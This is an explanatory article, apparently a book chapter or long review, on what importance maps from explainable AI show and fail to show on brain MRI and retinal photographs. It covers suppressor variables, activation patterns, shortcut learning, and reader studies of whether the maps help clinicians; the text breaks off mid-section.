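Here $V$ is the volume in cubic centimetres and $D$ is the severity of the disease, which is 0 for a healthy person. $R$ is the size of another region, on a scale where 0 is average. People with a large $R$ tend to have a large hippocampus. The disease does not affect $R$, and patients have the same range of $R$ as everyone else.

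A volume of 3.5 could therefore belong to a healthy person with an average $R$ or to a patient with a large one. A model that receives both measurements can solve for $D$:

$$D=\frac{3.5+0.3R-V}{0.6}$$

This gives $R$ a weight of 0.5, although $R$ alone does not predict disease. If $R$ and $D$ vary equally from person to person, the hippocampus alone accounts for 80% of the variation in disease, and adding $R$ accounts for the rest. $R$ is therefore a suppressor region, and training that optimizes for accuracy will favour using it.

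The table shows the map for four people, with contributions measured against a healthy reference ($R=0$, $V=3.5$).

| Person | R | V | Score | R contributes | Hippocampus contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, large R | 2 | 4.1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Ill, large R | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Ill, average R | 0 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ill, small R | −2 | 2.3 | 1 | −1 | +2 |

All four scores are correct. But the healthy person's map colours a healthy, irrelevant region as a source of risk, and if the software shows only positive values, the doctor sees only that region. The map of the patient with a large $R$ is worse, because all the colour falls on the healthy region and the hippocampus, the only part the disease has damaged, stays blank. This map still describes the model accurately, because the same hippocampus with an average $R$ would have produced a score of 0.

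In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for models that read brain activity. In one of their simulations, the first measurement had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition they wanted to detect, and the second had almost none (0.04). The best combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92, and it gave the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

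*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how common explanation methods treat a similar pair of measurements. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to the suppressor. So do counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to the input that would reverse the model's decision, and the more careful version of SHAP, which fills in missing values that fit the known ones. Erasing the suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a map that highlights it would pass the usual test of faithfulness. Haufe co-wrote both papers, but the results are mathematical derivations that readers can check.

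Whether these maps are wrong depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a measurement as important only if it is statistically associated with the thing the model predicts. Colouring $R$ is an error by that definition but correct by the definition of faithfulness. A developer who wants to know what the software would do with an altered scan needs the faithful map. A neurologist looking for disease would be better off with a map based on statistical association, but few maps are labelled with the definition they use.

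Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. Healthy people with a larger $R$ also tend to have a larger hippocampus, and the two effects cancel, so the score stays at 0. Across the whole population, the score has no relationship with $R$. Yet if someone edited a scan to shrink $R$ and left the hippocampus alone, the score would change. The phrase "the model used this region" is too vague to distinguish between the score's relationship with $R$ across people and its response to a change in $R$ alone.

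Real suppressors are easy to find. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Skull size probably plays the same part in brain-age models, and it ranks near the top for importance in several of them. It is hard to say how much of the colour on a typical dementia map comes from suppressors. The proofs concern simple models that add up weighted measurements, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a real suppressor will rarely be completely unrelated to the disease. There is no agreed answer to how much colour a suppressor should get if it is even weakly related.

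### From model weights to activation patterns

The first equation above describes how disease changes the brain. The second runs in the opposite direction, from the brain back to the disease. Haufe and colleagues call these forward and backward models, and point out that a doctor wants to see the forward one, whereas training produces the backward one. Their remedy converts the weights $w$ of a backward model into what they call an activation pattern $a$:

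$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad a_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,\hat s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the model's score, $x_i$ is the measurement of region $i$, and $\Sigma_x$ is the table of variances and covariances of all the measurements. The calculation shows how a region's size rises or falls with the score across many people, not how much weight the model gives the region.

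In the worked example the weights are 0.5 for $R$ and −1.67 for the hippocampus. If $R$ and $D$ each have a variance of 1, the hippocampus has a variance of 0.45 and its covariance with $R$ is 0.3. The score also has a variance of 1, so the pattern is

$$a_R=1\times0.5+0.3\times(-1.67)=0$$

$$a_V=0.3\times0.5+0.45\times(-1.67)=-0.6$$

The healthy region drops out, and the hippocampus gets −0.6, which is exactly the effect of the disease in the first equation.

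Brain researchers often call this the Haufe transformation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain areas. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* applies it to brain age. In the resulting pattern, image intensity fell with age in deep areas and rose at the borders of the grey matter, where the researchers suspect fluid had replaced tissue in older people.

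The method has strict conditions. It assumes that the model adds up weighted measurements, which a neural network does not do. It also assumes that whatever the score fails to explain in a region is unrelated to the score. Finally, the score has to be a good measure of the disease, because the pattern shows where the score is reflected in the brain, so a model that has learned to recognise old age would produce a map of ageing.

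The pattern is also of limited use to a neurologist because it comes from covariances over a group. It is the same for every patient, so it cannot explain why one woman's brain age came out at 75. With ordinary regression, it is also identical to the result of comparing each region with the diagnosis directly, without any model. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to more complex models under stated conditions, and PatternLocal also extends it to single cases. Both did well on artificial images, but these are quite different from the scans of patients in a memory clinic.

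### Diseased regions that the model ignores

Haufe and colleagues also warn of the reverse error, in which a model can give a small weight to a place that does carry the signal. They imagine a surgeon who uses a model's weights to decide where to cut and might remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should come out.

For example, suppose Alzheimer's disease shrinks the left and right hippocampus almost equally, and a patient has lost one unit of volume on each side. The four invented models below each add 10 points to her risk.

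| Model | Left contributes | Right contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × left loss | 10 | 0 |
| 10 × right loss | 0 | 10 |
| 5 × left loss + 5 × right loss | 5 | 5 |
| 15 × left loss − 5 × right loss | 15 | −5 |

As long as the two sides shrink together, these models make indistinguishable predictions. The developer's technical choices affect which model training produces. Penalising the total size of the weights tends to keep one side and drop the other, while penalising their squares tends to spread the weight evenly across both.

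Using both sides also adds little accuracy. If the two volumes measure the same underlying shrinkage equally well and have a correlation of 0.95, either one accounts for 95% of the variation in that shrinkage, and the two together account for about 97%. A neurologist who saw red only on the left might suspect a one-sided disorder, when the right side was unmarked only because it added little to the prediction.

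Sharing credit among regions that shrink together can also make the ranking misleading. Suppose ten such regions each contribute one point to the risk score, while an unrelated region contributes three. The unrelated region ranks first, although the other ten together account for most of the score.

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, studied 128 people with Alzheimer's disease and 290 healthy people. A simple model that received only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles had a balanced accuracy of 82.0%, about the same as the best standard neural network they trained (82.1%). A faithful breakdown of the simple model could not include the hippocampus as a separate item, because the hippocampus was not a separate input. Its absence from the breakdown would not be evidence that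 the patients' hippocampi were healthy.

Activation patterns avoid this error. The right hippocampus varies with the score even if the model never uses it, so the map colours it nearly as strongly as the left. But this map doesn't show which regions the model used, so a developer could not rely on it to find faults in the model.

### Shortcuts

A model can also predict the diagnosis from something other than anatomy. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks on their scans with the skull left in and with it removed, a routine step called skull-stripping. Balanced accuracy was 71% to 78% with the skull and 78% to 82% without it, depending on how they aligned the scans. The importance maps suggested that features outside the brain tissue were crucial to the networks' decisions.

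They then changed the training so that, at each step, the program drew an importance map of every scan and rewarded the network for having its relevance inside the brain. Networks trained this way reached 81% to 86% accuracy without skull-stripping, and their maps concentrated on deep tissue beside the ventricles. The result is promising, but there was no separate test set, so the accuracies may be too high. Because the reward depends on the map, a network might also learn to produce a tidier map while still using some information from outside the brain.

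A later study from the same group in Graz, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested whether skull-stripping itself reveals the diagnosis. Software that removes the skull from a scan leaves a sharp artificial edge around the brain. The researchers used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people matched for age and sex. They also made black-and-white versions by turning every voxel above a brightness threshold white and the rest black. The versions with the lowest threshold and no skull showed little more than a white silhouette of the brain. The table gives the average accuracy of networks trained on each version.

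| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The networks did almost as well on the silhouettes as on the complete images. The researchers conclude that the networks rely on the brain's outline, which skull-stripping makes stand out, and hardly use tissue texture.

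The silhouette result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. A shrunken brain has a different outline, so some of what the networks learned from the edge may have been a sign of disease. The researchers had warped every scan to a standard brain, but they note that this doesn't fully correct for shrinkage. The silhouettes show that a network can reach 78% from the outline alone, but not that a network given the whole scan relied on it. The high-threshold images reached 78.0% with the skull still in place, so most of the gain from skull-stripping is available without the artificial edge.

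We can't tell from the maps whether the model relied on the brain's outline. The colour was mainly along the edge of the tissue, but the researchers used a form of LRP, which seems to favour sharp boundaries on brain scans anyway. The average map from the silhouettes correlated at 0.58 with the map from the full skull-stripped scans, and the most important spots overlapped by only 15%.

*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a similar gain from skull-stripping, from 78.2% to 82.0%, but gives the opposite explanation, that stripping removes irrelevant noise. Stripping the same scans with a second program could help decide between the two explanations. The scores should stay much the same if the networks respond to real shrinkage, but shift if they respond to quirks of the software.

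*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* cites several studies in which the make of the scanner, its settings and the processing software changed the features of images and the behaviour of models trained on them. Statistical correction can leave some of these differences in the data if researchers apply it badly. If most patients in a collection come from a hospital whose scanner slightly blurs the border between grey and white matter, and most healthy volunteers come from a university with a sharper scanner, a network can predict the diagnosis from the blur. If it does, a faithful map will highlight the cortex, even though the blur comes from the scanner and not the disease.

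A patient's sex or race can serve as a shortcut in the same way. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in a training set are women, for example, a network gains accuracy by recognising women's brains. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that two kinds of neural network could identify both sex and race from brain MRI scans in three collections. When the researchers trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease using sets with different imbalances of race and sex, the networks could pick up these attributes as shortcuts, which biased the diagnoses.

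### Are half of all explanations spurious?

Siegel and colleagues write that up to 50% of explanations in real-world use may reflect spurious associations, but the 2023 article they cite, by Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, did not measure spurious associations. That article first appeared under the title *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*.

The study compared average importance maps from 502 people with a map of Alzheimer's changes pooled from 77 earlier studies. The Dice overlap was 0.50 for LRP, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.55 for Integrated Gradients. The researchers considered this fairly good agreement. The 50% figure presumably comes from taking an overlap of about half to mean that the other half is wrong.

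A Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a map can score low even if everything it highlights is inside the disease region. If an importance map highlights 100 voxels, all within a disease region of 300 voxels, the score is only 200/400, or 0.5. But the comparison is also biased toward higher scores, because the researchers tried 850 combinations of blurring and threshold for each method and reported the best.

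So the article cited for the 50% figure gives no real basis for it. The true share could be lower or higher. It will depend on the collection of scans, so a single percentage for all of neuroimaging would not mean much even if someone had measured it properly.

### When a map gives the shortcut away

Defenders of importance maps can fairly reply that developers need faithful maps to catch shortcuts. Tinauer and colleagues' first study supports them, because without the maps the researchers would have had only an accuracy figure by which to judge the model.

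This works when the shortcut lies where no sign of the disease could be, such as the skull, the neck or an empty corner of the image. Even then, colour there is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. A network might use the skull to judge head size, which would make it a legitimate suppressor. Wilming and colleagues note that the usual methods can't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that influences both the image and the diagnosis.

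The map is of little help when the model's shortcut lies in a region that disease could plausibly affect, because it shows where in the scan the evidence was but not what that evidence was. Red on the cortex could mean that the model responded to thinning from disease, thinning from normal ageing, blur from head movement or the softer contrast of one hospital's scanner, all of which occupy the same voxels. A neurologist would find the red patch reassuring in every case, although only thinning from disease would justify that reassurance.

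Skull-stripping makes this harder. Developers remove the skull from the scan so that the network can't base its score on it, but a highlighted patch outside the brain would have been the easiest sign to spot that the network was relying on something other than disease.

Finding a shortcut of this kind takes an experiment on the data. Developers can test the model at a hospital where patients and healthy people use the same scanner, or scan the same people on two machines and compare the scores. They can also train one network on balanced data and another on deliberately unbalanced data, as *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* did. A map can help them choose which of these experiments to run first.

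### Why the map can't guide treatment

Even a map with no suppressors, redundant regions or shortcuts would not show a doctor what to do for the patient. In the worked example, disease shrinks the hippocampus, and the model infers the disease from the shrinkage. The patient with an average $R$, a hippocampus of 2.9 cubic centimetres and a score of 1 has an ideal map, with all the colour on the damaged region. If a drug added 0.6 cubic centimetres to her hippocampus and did nothing else, her score would fall to 0 and the red patch would disappear, but $D$ would still be 1 and she would be as ill as before.

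Changing $R$ would be equally pointless. If the hippocampus adjusted to the new $R$, the score would stay the same. If it didn't, the score would change without affecting the disease. Only a treatment that acts on $D$ helps the patient, and $D$ does not appear on the map because it is not a region of the scan.

Real risk scores are less clear-cut, because damage to the hippocampus harms memory and could be a step toward dementia. But an importance map would look the same if that damage only accompanied dementia without contributing to it.

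*Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses one tempting use of importance scores, choosing treatments in intensive care. A model that predicts death will give weight to signs that a patient is dying. Changing one of those signs changes the prediction but may not help the patient. The paper calls it "irresponsible" to apply recommendations for changing a prediction to the real outcome. It cites work showing that, in general, identifying which change to a person's data would lead to a better outcome requires complete knowledge of what causes what. Observational data alone cannot provide that knowledge.

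Activation patterns do not solve this problem. A region whose measurements vary with the disease may be worth studying, but the region could be contributing to the disease or the disease could be changing the region. To learn whether protecting the hippocampus would protect people from dementia, researchers have to randomly assign some patients to receive a treatment that protects it and others to go without, then compare how many in each group develop dementia.

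## What do importance maps show on retinal photographs, and do they help eye doctors?

In diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, the lesions are visible, so an eye doctor can compare the areas an importance map highlights with the photograph. But the maps often miss lesions that experts have marked, and in reader studies, showing doctors the map as well as the model's answer has made them little more accurate than showing the answer alone. Other models use the same kind of photograph to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack. A doctor can't see that risk in the eye, and the maps tend to mark most of the structures in the photograph, so there is little for the doctor to check.

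### Heart risk in a photograph of the eye

The retina lets doctors look at small blood vessels without surgery, and high blood pressure and diabetes can damage those vessels. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 people to find out what else retinal photographs could show. When tested on people who were not in the training data, the networks estimated age to within 3.3 years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Researchers had not previously thought that retinal photographs contained some of this information.

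Another network predicted who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, based on 105 events among 11,835 people. Age alone scored 0.66, and a European risk calculator called SCORE scored 0.72. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72.

The researchers used soft attention to see where the information came from. In this method, a network learns a weight for each location in the image and uses the weights to combine the features from all locations. The map displays the weights. For each risk factor, three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps and ticked the features that each one highlighted. The maps were shuffled, and the doctors didn't know what any of them was meant to explain. The table gives the percentage of maps on which they agreed that a feature stood out.

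| Prediction | Vessels | Optic disc | Non-specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Long-term blood sugar | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

Hiding the prediction from the doctors was a good precaution, because a doctor who knew that a map explained blood pressure would expect it to highlight vessels. The doctors also didn't tick vessels by default, since they ticked them on only 1% of the maps for body mass index. Poplin and colleagues call the vessel results encouraging and take them, along with similar accuracy in two groups of people, as a sign that the predictions will be accurate elsewhere and reflect real disease processes.

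The maps are weak support for that because they explain separate, smaller networks, which the researchers describe as less powerful than the ones behind the reported accuracies. The two blood pressure rows also look odd together. The main network predicted systolic and diastolic pressure about equally well (R² of 0.36 and 0.32), and the two tend to rise and fall together, yet the maps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases for systolic pressure and 29% for diastolic. The maps can't show whether the main network used different evidence for each or the small diastolic network failed to learn where the evidence was.

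The table also has no row for cardiovascular events, so the evidence that vessels drive the heart-risk score is indirect. Later summaries can obscure this. The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* lists retinal vessels beside Poplin and colleagues' prediction of cardiovascular events and explains only in brackets that the finding concerns the risk factors.

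The result for sex was more productive. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) reports that another team followed it up and found that the ovalness of the optic disc and the path and angle of certain arteries play a part in predictions of sex. The maps did not show these details, but they helped researchers decide what to measure.

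### When the map marks most of what is there

Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, studied 6,127 people in Scotland who had type 2 diabetes but had never had a heart attack or stroke. They trained a network on photographs from routine eye screening to predict who would have a heart attack or stroke, or die of cardiovascular disease, within ten years. They tested it on 1,241 of them, who had 288 such events. The AUC was 0.691 on single photographs and 0.697 when the researchers averaged the predictions for a person's two eyes. A standard clinical calculator also had an AUC of 0.697.

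The researchers reported that their Grad-CAM maps showed that the optic disc, the macula (the central area that provides sharp vision) and the vessels mattered most. A healthy retinal photograph shows little else except the plain background between the vessels. The maps therefore give some assurance that the network wasn't relying mainly on the black border or a corner of the image, but they hardly narrow down which part of the retina it used.

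The published maps are averages over all the left eyes and all the right eyes in the test group. The camera centres each photograph on the macula, so the disc and macula fall in roughly the same place every time. But vessels branch differently in each person, so an average can only show the zone where large vessels usually run. Grad-CAM is also too coarse to isolate vessels. The network received photographs of 260 by 260 pixels, and its last layer shrinks them to a grid of about nine by nine cells. Each cell is nearly as wide as the optic disc and many times wider than a vessel, so any colour on a vessel also covers the tissue on both sides. The researchers call the maps explanations of cardiovascular events in the text but of the clinical risk score in the figure's caption, so it is unclear which prediction they explain.

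A sharper map wouldn't separate heart risk from age. The score from Syed and colleagues' network had a correlation of 0.66 with the clinical risk score, which depends heavily on age, and Poplin and colleagues' age maps highlighted vessels 95% of the time. A network that had learned only to recognise old eyes could therefore produce a similar map. Syed and colleagues' network had probably learned more than that, because its score still predicted events after they adjusted for the clinical score. Predictions of other risk factors raise the same concern. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) used photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar to examine how much a network's predictions of factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol depend on its ability to recognise age and sex.

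Maps for very different predictions also highlight the same few structures. The review's table lists the disc and vessels for narrowed neck arteries, age and sex, and the main vessel branches for calcium in the heart's arteries. Seeing these structures highlighted on a heart-risk map is therefore weak evidence about heart risk in particular. Comparing that map with one of the same eye from a network trained to predict age, to see where the two differ, would be more informative.

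Some importance maps don't highlight any particular region. *Detection of Myopia from Colour Fundus Photographs Using YOLO-Based Computer-Vision Models* (2026) reports Grad-CAM maps from two networks that detect short-sightedness. The colour spread diffusely over the back of the eye whether the network was right or wrong, so a doctor could not have used these maps to decide which answers to trust.

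### Isolating, erasing or building in the vessels

An experiment can test the role of the vessels more directly than a map can. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes an earlier study of high blood pressure in which software extracted the vessels from each photograph and the network received only those. Its performance improved to an AUC of 0.65, so the vessels alone carry some information about blood pressure, but not much. A picture of the vessels can't contain more information than the original photograph, so the network presumably learned more easily from the simpler pictures.

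*Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* ran the opposite test by erasing the vessels. The researchers used one program to find the vessels and another to paint over them with the surrounding background, then retrained their age and sex networks on the altered photographs. Like the blanked-out brain regions in Siegel and colleagues' benchmark, this tests what the rest of the image contains, not how the original network used the vessels. The painting may also leave faint smooth strips where the vessels were, and a network could learn to follow those.

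Some recent models use explicit information about the blood vessels. In *Explainable retinal deep learning for cardiovascular risk stratification*, Sathya and Magesh (2026) give their network a description of how the vessels connect, and they also analyse the vessels' width, twists and branching angles. A doctor might then learn that narrow arteries raised the score, whereas an ordinary importance map could show only that an artery was highlighted.

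They report an AUC of 0.94, far above the roughly 0.70 in the studies that tracked who later had heart attacks. But their photographs came from public collections of eye images, at least one of which, Messidor, is standard for grading diabetic retinopathy. It is unclear whether the 0.94 has anything to do with later heart disease. They also report a 31% improvement in interpretability, which is hard to evaluate because researchers have no agreed scale for it.

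*Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* (Jaganathan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem more plainly. Its risk categories are four grades of diabetic retinopathy plus hypertensive retinopathy, which is eye damage from high blood pressure. People with retinopathy do have more heart disease, but a network that sorts photographs into these categories is detecting eye disease, and a faithful map of what it uses would show eye lesions. The researchers write that saliency maps alone are "insufficient for clinical decision-making".

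*VAMPIRE* (2025) argues that ordinary photographs show too little of the smallest vessels. It instead uses OCT angiography, a scan that shows the capillaries more clearly, with a network designed to extract vessel features from it.

If a network's design steers it towards the blood vessels, a map that highlights them mostly reflects that design, so it no longer helps to show that the signal lies in the vessels.

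### Do the maps find the lesions in diabetic retinopathy?

Doctors know which signs of diabetic retinopathy to look for. The earliest are usually microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillaries. Later signs include bleeds, yellowish deposits called hard exudates, and pale patches called soft exudates. Van Craenendonck and colleagues compared retinal specialists' outlines of all four signs on photographs with maps from ten methods applied to three networks.

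Their score works as follows. They divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and ranked the cells by how many lesion pixels the experts had marked in them. Microaneurysms made up only 1% of the marked pixels but are crucial for spotting early disease, so each of their pixels counted about 47 times as much as a pixel of a bleed. The researchers then ranked the cells by the total importance in the map and compared the top 15 cells from each ranking:

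$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of cells in both top 15s}}{15}$$

If the experts had marked lesions in fewer than 15 cells, the denominator was that smaller number instead of 15. When lesions were marked in 15 or more cells, cells chosen at random would score about 0.15.

The combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51. The best, Grad-CAM on a network called VGG16, found seven or eight of the 15 cells on average. It scored 0.48 on 27 photographs the researchers had set aside. On its best photographs it found 11 of the 15 cells, but on one of its worst it gave no importance to a large bleed.

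The comparison favored Grad-CAM, which may explain why it ranked first here after failing to find the hippocampus on brain scans. The researchers tried Grad-CAM on every layer of each network and kept the layer that best matched the experts' outlines. They also scored the maps on a coarse grid, which hides how blurry Grad-CAM's maps are. For microaneurysms alone, guided backpropagation on another network did best. Microaneurysms are small dots with fairly sharp outlines, so a method that behaves like an edge detector could find many of them even if the network did not use them.

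The score measures plausibility, so a faithful map would score poorly if the network needed only some of the lesions. The most accurate of the three networks did not produce the maps that best matched the lesions. A doctor can conclude from this study that an uncoloured area may well contain disease, either because the map missed it or because the network didn't need that area.

### Ten doctors and nearly 1,800 photographs

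Google researchers led by Rory Sayres tested whether such maps help doctors grade retinopathy. Five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow graded nearly 1,800 photographs, according to Ophthalmology 360's *Algorithm Appears to Aid Diabetic Retinopathy Accuracy*. Each photograph appeared by itself, with a chart of the model's scores for the possible grades, or with both the chart and an Integrated Gradients map.

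Without help, the doctors caught 79% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. They caught 88% with the chart of the model's scores and 89% with both the chart and the map, so nearly all of the improvement came from the scores.

The map's effect was larger when doctors had to choose the exact grade. In eyes with retinopathy, they chose the correct one of five grades 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the chart, and 61.5% with both the chart and the map. The model alone was correct 57.5% of the time. These figures come from an abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which lists nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. Each of the doctors' figures has a margin of about 5.5 points, so the 4.6-point gain from adding the map to the chart is suggestive at best.

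In eyes without retinopathy, the map made the doctors less accurate because they more often saw disease that wasn't there. This matters in a screening programme, where most people have healthy eyes. But the doctors' specificity for moderate or worse disease remained high, so most of these errors were presumably healthy eyes graded as mild. Van Craenendonck and colleagues add that the effect became smaller as the doctors learned to use the maps. The display may be part of the cause, since a map scaled to its own highest value has bright spots even on a healthy retina.

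The maps did seem to help with certain photographs. Taly and colleagues mention poor-quality images, eyes with some retinopathy where the model was unsure, and advanced disease with features that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. The scars aren't the disease itself, but a doctor who notices them learns that someone has already treated the eye for advanced retinopathy.

With the model's help, the doctors became more confident but also took longer. The time per photograph fell with practice in all three conditions, and it fell most with the map. In most cases, however, the chart alone worked as well as the chart with the map. Similarly, neurosurgeons who later graded brain tumours benefited from a model's answer but not from its map.

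*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes two photographs on which the model's help made a difference. On one, two of three unaided doctors saw no retinopathy, although a panel of specialists had judged it moderate. The model also scored "no retinopathy" highest, but it gave some weight to moderate disease, and all three doctors who saw the scores chose the correct grade. In both examples, the doctors who got help saw only the scores, with no importance map, so a chart showing the model's uncertainty was enough to make them look again.

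### A network whose map is part of its calculation

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, published in 2025, tests a different kind of map. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM work out an explanation after the network has made its prediction. This network, called a sparse BagNet, makes its prediction from the map itself, and researchers have tried related designs on brain scans. It divides the photograph into overlapping patches 33 pixels wide and gives each patch $i$ its own evidence value $e_i$ for retinopathy. The evidence for the whole eye is the average of the $N$ patches:

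$$E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i$$

The network then turns this into a probability. During training, the program penalises it both for wrong answers and for the total size of the evidence values:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}+\lambda\sum_i|e_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the values towards zero, so the finished map has colour in only a few places. Each patch can affect the prediction only through its own value, so the map accurately shows which patches counted. It doesn't show what the network responded to inside a patch. A coloured patch also isn't necessarily diseased, because a network that adds up evidence can still use healthy tissue as a suppressor.

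The design works for early retinopathy because the lesions are small and local. The researchers warn that it may explain advanced disease less well, since lesions can then cover large parts of the retina. They call its accuracy comparable to a standard network's, which is fair for overall accuracy (90.6% against 91.4%). But the standard network had a clearly higher AUC (0.935 against 0.904) and detected more of the eyes with retinopathy (76.5% against 70.9%).

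The researchers drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence and checked whether each box contained a lesion that doctors had marked. On photographs from the collection used for training, 94% of the new network's boxes did, compared with 66% of boxes drawn from guided backpropagation on the standard network. On five outside collections, the figures ranged from 66% to 97% for the new network and from 0% to 34% for guided backpropagation. These percentages don't measure how many lesions the boxes missed.

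The boxes were also informative on supposedly healthy eyes. Two clinicians looked at 30 photographs that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as retinopathy. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as a single microaneurysm, that were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. The clinicians disagreed about whether some of the photographs showed retinopathy.

Six ophthalmologists, including three of the paper's authors, then judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. They worked without help, with the network's answer and its confidence, or with the answer and up to 12 boxes. Each condition had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild retinopathy and moderate retinopathy. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on three-quarters of them.

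| | No help | Answer | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The photographs were hard enough that ophthalmologists working without help scored below the 67% they would have reached by answering "retinopathy" every time. With the network's answer they reached 75.8%, about what they would have scored by copying it. The boxes added 2.8 points, or roughly ten more correct answers out of 360, but the difference was not statistically significant.

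The largest gain from the boxes was in mild retinopathy, where the evidence may be a few tiny dots and pointing to the right spot should help most. The paper concludes that explanations were most effective for such difficult decisions. Doctors did significantly better on mild cases with the boxes than without any help, but the 11.6-point gain over the network's answer alone could be chance (p = 0.13). For photographs the network got right, the paper reports a highly significant benefit of the boxes over the answer alone, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of ten answers overall. When the network was wrong, neither kind of help detectably changed accuracy, but there were only 15 such photographs in each condition.

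The effect on speed is more convincing. With boxes, the doctors took about a quarter less time than with the answer alone, and they were faster on both healthy and diseased eyes. In the Google study, however, help from the model made doctors slower. A few boxes may be quicker to check than a coloured overlay, or the difference may come from the task, because the doctors using boxes gave a yes or no answer instead of choosing among five grades.

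Practice could also explain some of the gain in speed. The paper lists the three conditions as consecutive tasks, and if the doctors did them in that order, they had the most practice by the time the boxes appeared. *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, a trial in Mexico, reduced this problem by randomly alternating between photographs with only the system's answer and photographs with both the answer and an explanation. The BagNet study's analysis also treats all 360 answers in a condition as independent, although they came from only six doctors, so its results are probably less certain than the p-values indicate.

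### Do clinicians understand what they are looking at?

Doctors tend to like these displays. For *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2021), 14 eye clinicians rated maps from 13 methods on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. Eleven said they would prefer to have an explainable system assist them. Deep Taylor had the highest median rating, 3.85 out of 5. Guided backpropagation came second, although according to the paper it acts as an edge detector. Integrated Gradients, the method in the Google study, scored 2.5. The clinicians rated how relevant the highlighted areas looked, and the outline of a pocket of fluid looks relevant whether or not the network used it.

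A display can also seem clear to doctors without making them more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of models that read medical images. In the more rigorous studies, heatmaps were associated with more trust and a greater sense of understanding, but their effect on diagnostic accuracy was limited or unclear. A doctor's belief that a map makes sense is therefore poor evidence that it is helping her.

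Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians: ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven cancer doctors. The clinicians first heard an introduction to the basics of AI, then assessed a model's analyses of OCT scans for eye damage caused by cancer drugs.

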